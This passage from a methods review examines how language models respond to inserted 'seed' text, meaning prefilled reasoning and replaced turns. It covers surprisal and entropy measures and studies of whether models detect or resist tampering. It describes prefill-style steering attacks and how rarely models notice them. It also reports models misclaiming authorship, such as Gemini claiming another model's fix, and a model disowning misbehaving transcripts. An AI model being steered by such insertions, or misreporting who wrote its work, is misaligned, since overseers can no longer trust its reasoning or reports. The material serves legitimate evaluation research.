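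Some of the models appear in more than one of these studies, so we can compare their results across seeds. R1 8B performed similarly with similar seeds, correctly answering 60% of the word problems with errors written by GPT-4.1 and 55% to 61% of those with errors written by GPT-5. The 70-billion-parameter R1 model reached 92% with the GPT-4.1 errors, but in the experiments by Yang and colleagues it kept no more than about half of its usual accuracy after a complete wrong solution. The questions in those experiments were different and often harder, but the gap is large enough that it is hard to discuss a model's recovery rate without saying what the seed was.

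### Moral stances in the reasoning and in the user's message

In two of the experiments already described, the inserted text took a moral position. Macar and colleagues added sentences against blackmail to a model's reasoning, and Wang and colleagues added reasoning that opposed Claude Opus 4.5's usual answers about ethics. Neither experiment measures how often a model recovers from its own bad moral reasoning, because Macar and colleagues pushed bad reasoning in a good direction, and Wang and colleagues may have used worse arguments than the model would produce.

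Other studies put the moral pressure in the user's message, which is a different experiment. In *Right or Wrong, Models Comply*, Kim and Flanigan (2026) told nine models that experts or most people favoured a particular answer, without giving reasons. On factual questions, models abandoned a wrong answer after a helpful nudge 40.2% of the time and a right answer after a misleading nudge 31.8% of the time. On moral questions, the figures were 36.8% and 37.1%. They conclude that models can't tell good moral pressure from bad.

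That conclusion depends on the answer key. Before any nudge, the models' answers matched the benchmark's moral answers only 50.3% of the time, about what chance would give on two-option questions. If the key is unrelated to a model's own judgment, "helpful" and "misleading" nudges don't differ for the model, because both oppose the answer it just gave. The two rates would then be about equal even for a model that resisted pressure sensibly. Someone choosing moral questions for a seeded experiment could have the same problem, and should first check that the unseeded model usually reaches the answer they intend to count as sound.

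Even with a good key, results from nudges don't apply to seeds, because an opinion in the user's message could easily have a very different effect from the same opinion in the chain of thought. A model may defer to a user out of politeness or trust in the experts mentioned, and a user's message normally contains things the model would not write. In Tsui's experiments, moving an error in a word problem from the model's turn to the user's raised average accuracy from 18% to 88%.

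### Checking the inserted text

Builders of these datasets usually filter what they insert. In *Measuring Weak-to-Strong Legibility of Reasoning Models*, Roytburg, Sridhar and Ippolito (2026) studied whether small models could spot errors in the reasoning of larger ones. They had Gemini 2.5 Pro insert one subtle error into a correct chain and carry it through to a wrong answer. They kept the new chain only if it was within 15% of the original length, contained no giveaway phrases such as "incorrect" or "I made a mistake", and ended in a different answer.

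The length filter removes edits that pad or rewrite the chain, but it can also change the mix of chains that remain. For law-school logic questions, 96.6% of the edited chains were within the limit, compared with 54.6% for graduate science questions. In mathematics, 98% of the edited chains from DeepSeek-R1 were within it, compared with only 44% of those from Gemma 3 12B. The filter keeps the chains that were easy to edit, which may partly explain differences between models.

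The ban on giveaway phrases removes chains that reveal their own flaw, but it may also leave inserted reasoning that sounds more confident than the model's own. Reasoning models write such phrases unprompted. Yang and colleagues quote one that wrote "I think I made a mistake" while returning to the question.

The answer-flip test matters most for a study of recovery. If the flawed step still leads to the right answer, a model can follow it without correcting anything, and the experimenter will count this as a recovery. Yee and colleagues checked for this by hand, and Tsui had another model follow each mistake to see whether it led to a wrong answer. Neither check shows whether the tested model would have made the mistake itself.

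Roytburg and colleagues acknowledge that Gemini may have left artefacts they did not control. Their results also suggest that inserted errors differ from natural ones even after filtering. They scored each small model by averaging its accuracy on flawed and sound chains, so guessing gives 50%. In mathematics, Phi-3-Mini scored 86.5% with inserted errors and 79.3% with natural ones. On the logic questions, it did worse with inserted errors (64.6%) than with natural ones (83.0%). The natural errors came from problems that most of the large models failed, so difficulty may account for some of this. The test also measured how well one model judges another's work, not recovery. Still, an experimenter can't assume that filtered inserted errors are always easier or always harder to spot than natural ones.

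Some researchers also imitate the way models reason. Phan and colleagues told GPT-5 to begin with phrases like "Okay, so" and to put the error in the earliest plausible calculation. Tsui asked GPT-4.1 for misread questions, bad plans and mistakes in carrying out a plan. This makes the seed as a whole look natural, but the tested model can still be very unlikely to write the flawed step. For example, the 32-billion-parameter model could have written almost all of the text leading up to "3 + 4 = 6", but it would be very unlikely to write the 6.

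Both studies also gave every model the same errors. A wrong sum might be a common mistake for a 1.5-billion-parameter model but one that a 70-billion-parameter model would almost never make. If the larger model recovers more often, it could be better at correcting mistakes, or the seed could be less like anything it would write.

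## Measuring how unlikely a seed is for the model

Filters can make a seed look natural to a reader or to another model. An experimenter who can see the tested model's token probabilities can also measure how unlikely the seed is for that model and how much it disturbs what the model writes next.

### Scoring the seed

A token's surprisal is the negative natural logarithm of the probability the model assigned to it from the preceding text, measured in nats. A token with a probability of 0.5 has a surprisal of 0.7 nats, and one with a probability of 0.001 has a surprisal of 6.9 nats.

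To score a seed, the experimenter puts together the exact input: the system prompt, the question, the chat formatting, any reasoning already written, and then the seed. The model processes this input once without generating anything, and the experimenter reads off the probability of each seed token given everything before it. The score is the average:

mean surprisal = −(1/n) × Σ ln p(token i | everything before it)

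*Mirostat* (2020), a paper on controlling the randomness of generated text, calls the mean surprisal the surprise rate. Many papers instead report perplexity, which is e raised to the mean surprisal and so ranks texts in the same order.

Here is the nurse seed, with invented numbers and one token per word. The last column gives the entropy of the model's prediction just before each token, which measures how spread out that prediction was.

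| Token | Probability | Surprisal (nats) | Entropy (nats) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Since | 0.02 | 3.9 | 2.8 |
| no | 0.10 | 2.3 | 2.4 |
| one | 0.60 | 0.5 | 1.1 |
| was | 0.80 | 0.2 | 0.7 |
| hurt | 0.30 | 1.2 | 1.6 |
| , | 0.95 | 0.1 | 0.2 |
| leaving | 0.002 | 6.2 | 2.6 |
| it | 0.40 | 0.9 | 1.5 |
| out | 0.90 | 0.1 | 0.4 |
| is | 0.25 | 1.4 | 1.7 |
| the | 0.20 | 1.6 | 1.8 |
| kinder | 0.005 | 5.3 | 2.3 |
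| choice | 0.30 | 1.2 | 1.4 |

The surprisals add up to 24.9 nats, so the mean is 24.9 ÷ 13 = 1.92 nats per token. The model would write this exact sentence about once in 70 billion attempts, but that figure exaggerates how unusual the sentence is. A sentence of the same length that averages 0.6 nats per token, which could be ordinary for the model, would still come up only about once in 2,400 attempts.

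The experimenter therefore needs to compare the seed's score with the scores of sentences the model writes at the same position. If the first sentences of the 100 unseeded chains average 0.6 nats and the highest scores 1.4, the seed is less likely than any of them. But most of those sentences probably just restate the facts, and if the model usually reasons well, even the bad arguments it writes itself may be unlikely. A fairer comparison uses only flawed opening sentences. If the experimenter samples 1,000 chains and finds a handful of flawed openings that score 1.2 to 1.8 nats, the seed is only slightly above their range.

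Experimenters should score both sets of sentences with the same unadjusted probabilities. Many sample at a temperature below 1, which favours likely tokens, so the model's own sentences will score as more likely than they would at a temperature of 1. This is fine as long as the comparison sentences are sampled with the same settings as the rest of the experiment.

The entropy column helps find where a seed goes wrong. Entropy is the average surprisal of a next token sampled from the model at a temperature of 1, so surprisal minus entropy averages zero in text sampled that way. "Since" has a high surprisal partly because the model could have opened the sentence in many ways, and its surprisal exceeds the entropy by only 1.1 nats. "Leaving" exceeds it by 3.6 and "kinder" by 3.0. These two words express the bad argument, so the seed's argument seems to make it unlikely more than its phrasing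 does.

### Keeping the exact context

Ardoin, Schäfer and Wunder (2026), in *LLM Self-Recognition*, showed how much perplexity depends on the preceding text. They had four small models write one- or two-sentence summaries of BBC news articles, and tested whether perplexity could separate each model's summaries from human ones. With the original prompt, the model's summary had lower perplexity than the human one in 97% to 99.7% of random pairs. Without the prompt, this fell to between 32% and 52%, where 50% is chance. For one model, the human summaries tended to have lower perplexity than its own.

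So an experimenter who scores the nurse seed as a standalone sentence learns almost nothing about whether the model would write it when answering the nurse. Leaving out the chat formatting or the earlier reasoning could also change the score, though probably by less.

### Measuring the entropy of what follows

A seed can also change how certain the model is afterwards. At each later token, the experimenter calculates the entropy of the prediction:

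entropy = −Σ p(token) × ln p(token), summed over every token the model could write next

Researchers can compare the model's entropy after the seed with its entropy after a sentence it wrote itself at that point, over the same number of tokens. If entropy averages 0.9 nats over the first 50 tokens after the seed and 0.5 after the model's own sentences, the seed has left the model less certain of what to write.

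In *Sleight of Word Benchmark*, Cetoli (2026) used a version of this test that needs fewer resources on 19 open models. Whenever a model wrote "the" in its answer to a factual question, Cetoli replaced it with an unrelated word such as "scarf" or "canoe". When asked for the capital of Australia, one model continued from "Canoe" to "Canoeberra" before correcting itself to Canberra. Cetoli averaged surprisal and entropy over the eight tokens after each replacement, leaving out the inserted word, and subtracted the averages for a whole unaltered answer. Surprisal rose in every model, by 0.06 to 0.54 nats, and entropy rose by 0.16 to 0.92.

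Two shortcuts make those figures rough. Averages over a whole answer mix easy and hard positions, so some of the rise could come from where "the" tends to occur. Cetoli notes that continuing the unaltered answer from each replacement would have been more thorough. The entropy calculation used only the 20 most likely tokens, which caps entropy at ln 20 (about 3 nats) and probably understates the largest rises.

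### How certain models are when they continue their own text

Replacing "the" with "scarf" is a crude intervention. G. and Lindsey studied text that reads normally but that the model may not have written. They found that the entropy of a model's predictions was three to four times lower on its own text than on off-policy text, across several model families and sizes.

G. and Lindsey tested whether low entropy simply means that AI-written text is easy to predict. They had five models read one another's answers to 20 open-ended questions, such as how vaccines work or how to make a good cup of coffee. Models tended to be more certain when reading their own answers. If some answers were just easier to predict, every model should have been more certain when reading those. The gap grew with model size, from about 0.1 nats at around 2 billion parameters to about 0.4 nats at 70 billion. If that trend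 continues, off-policy seeds could disturb today's larger models more, but G. and Lindsey tested only models well behind the frontier.

The effect comes from post-training, the stages that turn a text predictor into an assistant. A model that has only learned to predict other people's text gains nothing from treating its own output differently. G. and Lindsey followed the effect through two later stages: supervised fine-tuning, in which the model learns to imitate example answers, and direct preference optimisation, in which it learns from pairs of answers where one is marked as better. These stages were enough to produce some of the effect, which surprised them because neither trains the model on answers it is generating at the time. They suggest that post-training may make the model more confident in the assistant's turn, and that this leads to more unsurprising tokens, which further increase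 its confidence. They call this account incomplete.

The drop in entropy occurred mainly in the assistant's turn and was largest when the model was playing its default assistant character. Experimenters who use a system prompt to give the model a different character should therefore measure a new baseline with that prompt.

### From a surprising token to an uncertain model

G. and Lindsey then measured what a single token does. They fixed a context, recorded the entropy H of the model's next prediction, and added one token from that prediction. The token could be the most likely one or one much further down the list. They called its surprisal S and recorded the new entropy H′. The results roughly fitted a straight line:

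(H′ − H) ÷ H ≈ a × (S − H) ÷ H + β

The left-hand side is the proportional change in entropy. On the right, (S − H) ÷ H is the excess surprise, which is how far the token's surprise S exceeds its expected value H, as a fraction of H. The coefficient a measures how sensitive the model is to excess surprise, and β is the proportional change in entropy after a token exactly as surprising as expected.

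They fitted this line in three settings: an assistant model in a chat, the same model reading web text without chat formatting, and the model before post-training, also reading web text. The sensitivity a was similar in all three, but β was strongly negative in the chat and close to zero in the other two. So in a chat, the model becomes more certain after an ordinary token, and a surprising token counteracts this increase in certainty.

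Suppose, using invented values, that a is 0.1 and β is −0.3. Entropy then falls by 30% after a token exactly as surprising as expected. "Leaving" in the nurse seed has an excess surprise of (6.2 − 2.6) ÷ 2.6, or about 1.4, so entropy falls by only 16%. The seed can therefore leave the model less certain than it would otherwise have been, even though entropy falls after every token.

The formula describes one step, and chaining it across a whole seed would be a mistake, because a constant fall of 30% per token would soon leave almost no uncertainty. G. and Lindsey took the chat measurements at the start of the model's reply, in 20 contexts, so the size of the effect could be quite different in the middle of a long chain of thought.

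G. and Lindsey also tested whether surprise causes the change in entropy or merely accompanies it. A model's activations are the numbers it computes as it processes each token. They sorted activations by how surprising the incoming token was and averaged each group to get a typical pattern for each level of surprise. They then pushed the model's activations partway towards one of these patterns while leaving the text unchanged. Pushing towards a high-surprise pattern raised the entropy of the next prediction, and pushing towards a low-surprise pattern lowered it.

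In a similar test, patterns for entropy itself had almost no effect. The patterns covered a range of 0.93 nats, but the model's actual entropy in chats moved by only about 0.04 nats. The model therefore seems to carry an internal signal of how surprising its input is, and this signal affects how certain its next prediction is. G. and Lindsey don't know how the signal does this, or what else affects the model's certainty.

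### The model's own words after a different question

G. and Lindsey used openings such as "Haggis is" to measure what happens when a model's own words clash with the topic it was about to choose. They wrote eight pairs of prompts. In each pair, one prompt left the topic open ("Think of a food") and the other named it ("Describe haggis"). They first sampled 50 answers to each open prompt. In all eight pairs, the assistant model's answers concentrated on fewer topics than those of the model before post-training, which suggests that the assistant model had largely settled on a topic before writing its first word.

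They then placed the model's own opening for the named topic after each prompt in the pair, and measured entropy from the 6th to the 300th token. In all eight pairs, the assistant model's entropy was higher when the prefill followed the open prompt. (One sentence of the paper gives the opposite direction, but its figure and its discussion agree on this one.)

The clash may not be the only cause, because an open prompt might make the writing less certain for other reasons. The model before post-training provides a partial check. Its entropy was lower after the open prompt, presumably because the prefill narrowed a wide-open question. So open prompts don't raise entropy in general, although they could still do so in assistant models. Adding a condition in which the model chose haggis itself would have separated the two explanations better.

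G. and Lindsey conclude that a model behaves differently after a prefill than it does naturally, and that this complicates using prefills in evaluations. Their evidence for a difference is good, but their prompts had no flawed stance to recover from and no sound conclusion to reach. The experiments therefore don't show whether or how much off-policy text changes the recovery rate.

Cetoli's results come a little closer to measuring recovery, because judge models checked whether each answer was still correct. Across the 19 models, a larger rise in surprisal was associated with fewer correct answers. The correlation calculated from the published figures is about −0.57, but it weakens to −0.33 without gpt-oss-20B, which had both the largest rise and the fewest correct answers. The models also differ in many other ways, so this is only weak evidence against the idea that odder text makes models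 recover more often.

### Surprisal and self-recognition

A model may recognise its own writing by its low surprisal, and some evidence points that way. Wataoka, Takahashi and Ri (2024), in *Self-Preference Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge*, had models choose the better of two chatbot replies and compared their choices with human ones. Most of the models favoured low-perplexity replies more strongly than people did, and by about the same amount whether or not they had written them. This suggests that models that seem to favour their own work are favouring familiar text.

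Other experiments don't fit so well. Ackerman and Panickssery (2024), in *Inspection and Control of Self-Generated-Text Recognition Ability in Llama3-8b-Instruct*, gave a model pairs of texts and asked which one it had written. Its own text had the lower perplexity in 54% to 99% of comparisons with human text, depending on the dataset. But perplexity barely correlated with the model's answers (at most 0.16). In most cases the model would have done better by choosing the text with the lower perplexity.

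*Self- and Other-Labels Induce Bidirectional Bias in LLM Judges* (2026) reports that telling a judge model who wrote a text changes its score, although the text and its perplexity stay the same. *Self-Preference Bias in Rubric-Based Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026) found that, on a coding benchmark, judge models wrongly gave credit to their own answers 1.88 times as often as to other models' answers when they recognised the answers as their own, and 0.72 times as often when they did not. Some of the preference also remained among the quarter of answers with the lowest perplexity.

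G. and Lindsey offer a way to reconcile these results. They asked Llama 3.1 70B to answer a prompt and then report whether someone else had written the beginning of its answer. To test what this report depends on, they used a technique called patching to change the stored activations for the user's prompt, which the model uses as it writes. For example, after the model had freely answered "Think of a food", they replaced the stored activations for that prompt with those for "Describe haggis". The visible text stayed the same, but the model's answer no longer matched the topic in the stored activations.

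This change made the model wrongly report a prefill in all eight pairs, but in only five when it was made at the first token of the answer. The reverse change suppressed correct reports. In five pairs where short prefills reliably triggered detection, the model had given a probability of 0.56 to 0.99 to reporting a prefill. Replacing the stored activations with ones that matched the prefilled topic lowered this to below 0.01 in four pairs and to 0.16 in the fifth. The replacement worked even after the answer was finished, just before the model gave its verdict. The model therefore seems to compare its answer with the stored topic only when it needs to report.

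They then split the effect of the change into two parts. The part along the internal patterns for surprise and entropy did not change the verdict, and the rest reproduced the full effect. So at least in this model and on these prompts, explicit recognition does not depend on the surprise signal that changes entropy. Perplexity could then matter for how a model continues or judges a text but be of little use for predicting whether the model will claim to have written it.

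Cetoli's results also show that models with a larger rise in surprisal don't always remark on an odd word more often. The model with the largest rise did so in 13% of its answers, while Qwen2.5-14B did so in 46% with a rise only a third as large. Asking a model whether it wrote the seed can't replace measuring surprisal and entropy, and a model could still report an insertion when the seed scores as likely.

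### Where the scores mislead

A model assigns high probability to bland text almost anywhere. "Okay, let me think about this" could open a chain of thought on nearly any question, so adding it to a seed makes the seed score as more likely without making the argument more natural. If those words add eight tokens at 0.2 nats each, the nurse seed's mean falls from 1.92 to 1.26 nats per token, which is below the highest mean among the model's own sentences. The experimenter should therefore score the flawed sentence separately.

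Repetition has a similar effect. In one experiment from *Emergent retokenization symmetry in large language models*, surprisal fell from about 2.5 to 0.06 nats per token when the context already contained the same passage split into different tokens. A seed that copies phrases from the nurse's question will therefore look likely even if the model would never have repeated them at that point.

A low average surprisal can also hide one very unlikely token. For example, a 30-token seed might end in "3 + 4 = 6". If the first 29 tokens average 0.2 nats and the model gives the 6 a probability of 0.0001, or 9.2 nats, the mean is (5.8 + 9.2) ÷ 30 = 0.5 nats. That mean looks ordinary, even though the model would almost never write the 6, which is the token that makes the seed wrong. Reporting the mean, the highest surprisal and the surprisal of the tokens that introduce the flaw would reveal the problem.

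The score also can't separate unusual style from unusual content, which may affect the model differently. In tests by Wang and colleagues, a mismatch in style mainly affected whether models flagged a prefill, while a mismatch with the models' preferences mainly affected whether they returned to their usual answer. Two seeds with the same mean surprisal could therefore produce quite different recovery rates.

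A low score also doesn't prove that the model wrote the text. Ackerman and Panickssery compared Llama 3 8B's news summaries with those of an older related model, Llama 2 13B. Llama 3 8B's own summaries had the lower perplexity in only 46% of pairs on one dataset and 53% on another. Seeds from a closely related model can pass the check even if they contain mistakes that the tested model no longer makes.

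Finally, many commercial interfaces don't provide the probabilities this method needs. Wataoka and colleagues had to leave GPT-4 and GPT-3.5 out of their perplexity analysis for this reason, although GPT-4 had shown the strongest preference for its own replies. An experimenter can score the seed with an open model instead, but this measures how unlikely the seed is for the open model. If the closed model's chain of thought is visible, the experimenter can sample it many times and look for sentences that make the same argument as the seed, which is slower but more relevant.

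## Testing whether the model recognises the seed, and whether that changes recovery

A seed's surprisal doesn't show whether the model will treat the seed as someone else's text. An experimenter can check this by measuring both detection (whether the model can tell that someone inserted text) and resistance (whether it moves away from the inserted position). Detection biases a recovery experiment only if it changes how often the model recovers, so the experimenter also needs to know how detection and resistance are related.

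### Asking the model who wrote the text

In the basic test, the model continues from the seed to its answer. The experimenter then asks, in a follow-up turn, whether the model wrote all of its earlier text or somebody inserted part of it. Asking earlier would warn the model and could change the recovery rate. The experimenter also asks the same question about transcripts the model wrote without a seed.

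Suppose the model flags an insertion in 40 of the nurse's 100 seeded transcripts and in 10 of 100 untouched ones. Balanced accuracy averages its success on the two sets:

balanced accuracy = (share of seeded transcripts flagged + share of untouched transcripts accepted) ÷ 2 = (40% + 90%) ÷ 2 = 65%

Guessing gives 50% accuracy, and so does flagging every transcript. Wang and colleagues found that Claude Opus 4.6 came close to flagging every transcript from SWE-bench, a set of real software bugs to fix. It denied writing most of its own successful attempts, as well as other models' work. Without the untouched transcripts, its detection would have looked excellent.

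The same problem affects one of their most striking results. When shown transcripts in which an AI agent seriously misbehaved, Claude Opus 4.5 denied having written them in 88% of cases. They had no transcripts of Opus itself misbehaving in this way, so they couldn't measure how often it would disown its own misconduct.

An absurd seed is a useful second control. Wang and colleagues had a model rewrite their inserted texts in pirate dialect. Opus 4.5 flagged 93.2% of these, but Qwen3-coder flagged only 0.1%. If a model accepts pirate dialect as its own writing, its acceptance of the nurse seed is not evidence that the nurse seed looks natural.

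The experimenter should score resistance without looking at the model's answer about who wrote the seed. Wang and colleagues had one model judge whether each continuation ended up taking the inserted position, and a second judge model agreed closely with the first.

### How wording and warnings change the result

Wang and colleagues used a standard question that mentioned prefill attacks and required an immediate answer, and they also tested three other versions on Opus 4.5. When the inserted text was reasoning that opposed the model's preference, balanced accuracy was 72% with the standard question, 96% with a version that let the model reason before answering, and 86% with one that explained how prefills work and listed signs to look for. The third version, which didn't mention tampering, gave lower accuracy than the standard question in every condition.

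Asking the model to reason first doesn't always help. On the SWE-bench transcripts, a prompt that asked for careful thought raised Opus 4.6's score from 54.3% to 78.0% but lowered Opus 4.5's from 80.0% to 52.2%, which is about chance. The same model can therefore seem aware or unaware depending on the wording, so a low score on one version of the question is weak evidence that the model can't recognise the seed.

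Warning the model before it continues has a larger effect. Wang and colleagues added a system prompt telling the model that some of its text might be inserted and that it should refuse to be steered by text it hadn't written. When the inserted text opposed Opus 4.5's preference, resistance rose by 17 to 45 percentage points and detection by 24 to 28. In tests with complete earlier turns, resistance on untouched transcripts also rose, from 1% to 12%, so the warning made the model distrust some of its own answers.

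The warning shows that suspicion can increase resistance, but it also instructs the model to resist. The recovery rate after the warning is therefore a poor estimate of how often the model recovers without one.

Models rarely mention an insertion unless someone asks. In another experiment, Wang and colleagues gave 14 models the same 198 conversations, usually with one of the assistant's turns replaced. When they asked the models to continue, fewer than 1% of any model's replies mentioned tampering. When they asked for the probability of tampering, Opus 4.6 rated a replaced turn as more suspicious than an untouched one about 80% of the time.

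One of these conversations was about coping with a Holocaust denier, and the replacement was a passage about a software tool called LangChain. Claude Sonnet 4 put the probability of tampering at 100% when asked. When told only to continue, it ignored the passage and continued the original conversation. An experimenter who searches continuations for remarks about tampering will miss cases like this and may count them as ordinary silent returns to the usual answer.

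### Misleading clues about authorship

A model can answer correctly about authorship without recognising the text. The hidden tags, for example, shifted Opus 4.5's answers on chat transcripts. On software tasks, they shifted its answers by 8.5 points in the other direction, but that is only four transcripts out of 47, so it may be noise.

Success can also mislead models about whether they wrote something. Wang and colleagues found that GPT-5.2 and Gemini were more likely to claim a bug fix as their own if it had worked. In one case, Gemini 2.5 Pro claimed a successful fix by Claude Sonnet 4.5 and wrote, "I remember the whole thinking process." *Self-Generated Text Recognition* (2026) describes a more general tendency for models to claim text they judge to be of higher quality.

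This matters for recovery because a chain of thought that recovers usually looks better than one that doesn't. A model may therefore be more willing to say it wrote the seed after recovering from it, which would make detection and recovery seem less closely related than they are.

A visible change of mind can also lead the model to flag the seed. When Opus 4.5 explained why it had flagged a made-up earlier turn, half of its explanations cited a contradiction within that turn. If the nurse's model argues for leaving the dose out and then concludes that she must record it, that contradiction may prompt it to flag the seed. Detection would then seem to have caused the recovery, although the recovery came first.

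An experimenter can avoid both problems by copying the transcript up to the end of the seed and asking the question there, in a separate run, so that the model has no recovery to judge. However, the experimenter can then no longer pair each answer with a particular continuation, and has to compare recovery rates between seeds that the model often flags and seeds that it rarely flags.

### How often Claude Opus 4.5 detected and resisted the text

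The main experiment by Wang and colleagues used 1,527 low-stakes questions, such as whether to prefer a wildflower garden or a manicured lawn. It kept only the questions on which a model made the same choice across all seven paraphrases, which left 652 for Opus 4.5. Eight models had enough stable preferences to be included.

They tried both text arguing for the model's usual choice and text arguing for the alternative, each in all three positions: the reasoning, the opening of the visible answer and an earlier turn.

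When the inserted reasoning argued for the alternative, Opus 4.5 flagged about 35% of the insertions and no untouched transcripts, for a balanced accuracy of 67.6%. It resisted the inserted position in 48.6% of cases. Across all the models, positions and directions, the correlation between balanced accuracy and resistance was only 0.08.

That correlation compares whole conditions. It can't show whether Opus resisted more often in the particular cases that it flagged. For inserted reasoning, the published figures give this approximate breakdown:

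| | Resisted the inserted position | Followed it |
|---|---|---|
| Flagged the insertion | 24% | 11% |
| Did not flag it | 25% | 40% |

Opus therefore resisted in about 69% of the cases it flagged and 38% of those it didn't. Detection and resistance tended to occur together, despite the weak correlation between conditions. But about half of the resistance occurred without detection, so removing flagged cases would not remove all the cases in which the model moved away from the text.

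The breakdown doesn't show that detection caused resistance. Wang and colleagues asked about authorship after the continuation, so the model could have flagged the text because it had already departed from the text's reasoning. An especially implausible argument could also have caused both detection and resistance. To separate these explanations, an experimenter has to vary how foreign the text is without changing its argument.

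### Changing the phrasing without changing the argument

Wang and colleagues had four other models rephrase the inserted texts, which originally came from the tested model. The rephrased versions kept the same position and arguments, and the longer ones stayed close to the original length. The researchers then used a regression to estimate how phrasing and direction changed the odds of detection and resistance. The odds are the probability that something happens divided by the probability that it doesn't, so a probability of 80% gives odds of 4.

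For Opus 4.5, the estimates were:

| Change to the inserted text | Odds of detection multiplied by | Odds of resistance multiplied by |
|---|---|---|
| Another model's phrasing, when the text supports the model's preference | 4.7 | 1.6 |
| Another model's phrasing, when the text opposes the model's preference | 4.2 | 1.0 |
| Opposing the model's preference instead of supporting it, in the model's own phrasing | 1.7 | 32 |

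The middle row combines the published estimates for phrasing and for its interaction with direction. It is the most relevant to a recovery experiment, because a flawed seed normally argues against the answer the model would usually give. If Opus flags 35% of the insertions to begin with, multiplying the odds by 4.2 raises detection to about 69%, while resistance stays almost the same.

The 1.6 in the first row is uncertain because it depends on the choice of regression. Wang and colleagues preferred a second version, which allowed for some questions provoking more resistance than others. That version gave a figure of about 1.1, and its uncertainty range was consistent with no effect.

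The factor of 32 mostly shows that Opus tends to return to its usual answer. When the inserted text supports that answer, resisting the text means abandoning the answer, which Opus rarely does. A resistance rate of 48.6% with opposing text would correspond to only about 3% with supporting text.

These results count against foreign phrasing as the main cause of recovery. If recognising foreign text made Opus return to its usual answer, rephrasing should have raised resistance along with detection. The earlier breakdown gives a rough idea of how large the rise should have been. Opus resisted about 30 percentage points more often when it flagged the text. If flagging caused that whole difference, raising detection by 34 points would raise resistance by about 10:

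expected rise in resistance = 0.34 × 30 points ≈ 10 points

A rise from 48.6% to about 59% would multiply the odds of resistance by 1.5. The estimate for opposing text was 1.0 in the first regression and 0.8 in the one Wang and colleagues preferred. This comparison is approximate because the regressions pool all three positions, but neither estimate suggests that foreign phrasing made Opus resist more.

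The other models give broadly similar results. Across the eight models, opposing the model's preference multiplied the odds of resistance by between 6.5 and 32. For opposing text, another model's phrasing multiplied those odds by between 0.6 and 1.4. The contrast is especially clear for Claude Haiku 4.5, where another model's phrasing multiplied the odds of detecting opposing text by about 16 but the odds of resistance by only 1.1. Gemini 3 Flash is less informative because another model's phrasing didn't make it detect more insertions.

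Wang and colleagues also repeated the test on questions where Opus 4.5 had a weaker preference, as measured by its consistency across the seven paraphrases. Opus resisted the insertions much less often on these questions but detected them about as often. This too is what one would expect if the model were returning to a strong preference and not reacting to unfamiliar phrasing.

In one experiment, however, detection and resistance both fell. Wang and colleagues showed the models five examples of their own ordinary responses before asking them to write the text for insertion. Opus 4.5's detection of opposing text fell from 34% to 6% for inserted reasoning and to zero in the other two positions. Resistance fell by less. Closer imitation may reduce resistance a little, or the examples may have changed the arguments as well as the phrasing, for instance by making the arguments less emphatic.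 The rephrasing experiment is better evidence because it kept the arguments the same.

Even that experiment can't separate the effect of an argument being bad from the effect of the model being unlikely to make it. Every opposing text supported an option that the model had rejected in all seven paraphrases, so the model would have been unlikely to make the argument in any wording. The experimenter in the nurse example can expect that rewriting the seed in the model's voice will barely change the recovery rate, but replacing it with a bad argument that the model actually makes could change the rate much more.

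### Applying the results to moral reasoning

The texts in the model's "own" phrasing were off-policy. Wang and colleagues told each model that it was helping with an experiment, named a position, and asked for text leaning towards it. A model may write differently on request than when it answers a question. The large fall in detection after the models saw examples of their ordinary responses suggests that this happened. The rephrasing experiment therefore compared two kinds of off-policy text, one less like the model's ordinary writing than the other.

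The low-stakes questions also deliberately excluded moral dilemmas, because a model may reject immoral text without recognising that someone inserted it. This seems to have happened on the separate questions about ethics and the model's own conduct. Wang and colleagues examined 493 continuations from those questions in which a model resisted the inserted text, and the model almost never disowned it. When Opus objected explicitly, it criticised the question or treated the text as its own mistake.

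This suggests that most recoveries do not depend on the model openly disowning the text, which is encouraging for experiments with moral seeds. But on these questions, Wang and colleagues varied only the direction and position of the text. Testing moral arguments in both familiar and foreign phrasing would give more direct evidence.

The imitation reasoning block is another problem because Opus 4.5 rarely writes one in its visible reply to a casual question. The model cited an odd structure in 97% of its explanations for flagging inserted reasoning, and nearly all of these concerned the visible tag that opened the block.

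The tag may not have been the real reason Opus flagged those transcripts, though. The untouched reasoning examples that Wang and colleagues print contain the same kind of block, and Opus flagged no untouched transcripts. If those examples are typical, the tag alone was not enough to make Opus flag a transcript. Either way, the 67.6% figure may not apply to text inserted in a model's actual reasoning.

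### Detecting edits in actual reasoning

Experimenters can edit the reasoning itself in many open models. In *Can Reasoning Models Detect Changes to their Chains of Thought?*, Napa, Singh and colleagues (2026) tested four such models on questions from science, mathematics and other academic subjects. They modified a random half of the chains of thought and asked the models whether anyone had changed their reasoning.

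When warned that their reasoning might have been modified, the models were usually only slightly better than chance at detecting changes, and without the warning they were at chance. Even when the second half of a chain had been deleted, or the whole chain replaced with another model's, their improvement over guessing was often not statistically significant.

The models detected changes to other models' reasoning about as well as changes to their own. Napa and colleagues conclude that the models were detecting general oddities rather than departures from their own style. In the Claude models, by contrast, foreign phrasing made detection much more likely. The experiments used different models and tasks, and either difference could explain the discrepancy.

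In another test, the researchers told the models that someone had changed one step and asked them to find it. The models' success depended heavily on the kind of edit. On a mixed set of academic questions, they found an irrelevant sentence about the Amazon rainforest in 42.5% to 89.5% of cases. When the change was a paraphrased or deleted step, they found it in only a few percent of cases.

The nurse seed is probably harder to spot than the rainforest sentence because it concerns the question at hand. Napa and colleagues tested something closer to it by inserting a relevant sentence that did not follow from the reasoning. When asked whether someone had modified the chain, the models scored well below chance, which is strange because a model that accepted every chain would still score about 50%. Some models may have failed to answer in the format the automatic scorer expected. Still, the result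 gives no evidence that models can reliably recognise a relevant sentence as inserted.

Napa and colleagues extended an informal 2025 experiment on two older open models, DeepSeek R1 and gpt-oss-120b. Its researchers took half-finished reasoning about mathematics problems and replaced the last sentence. When the replacement was another model's paraphrase of the original sentence, both models did about as well as chance at identifying it. When the replacement was "I'm a pirate!", R1 reported tampering in 42.2% of cases and gpt-oss in 1.4%.

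The low figure for gpt-oss may be partly due to the instructions, because the researchers found it hard to make the model understand that someone could edit its reasoning. In one example, R1 noticed the pirate sentence, considered whether someone had inserted it, and then went back to solving the problem. The sentence had no bearing on the mathematics, so R1 didn't have to correct anything after detecting it. A high detection rate for irrelevant text is therefore weak evidence of whether detection helps a model recover from a plausible mistake.

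In models like these, explicit recognition is unlikely to explain a high recovery rate from a fluent, relevant seed. The model could still ignore the seed or become less certain after it without being able to report that someone inserted it.

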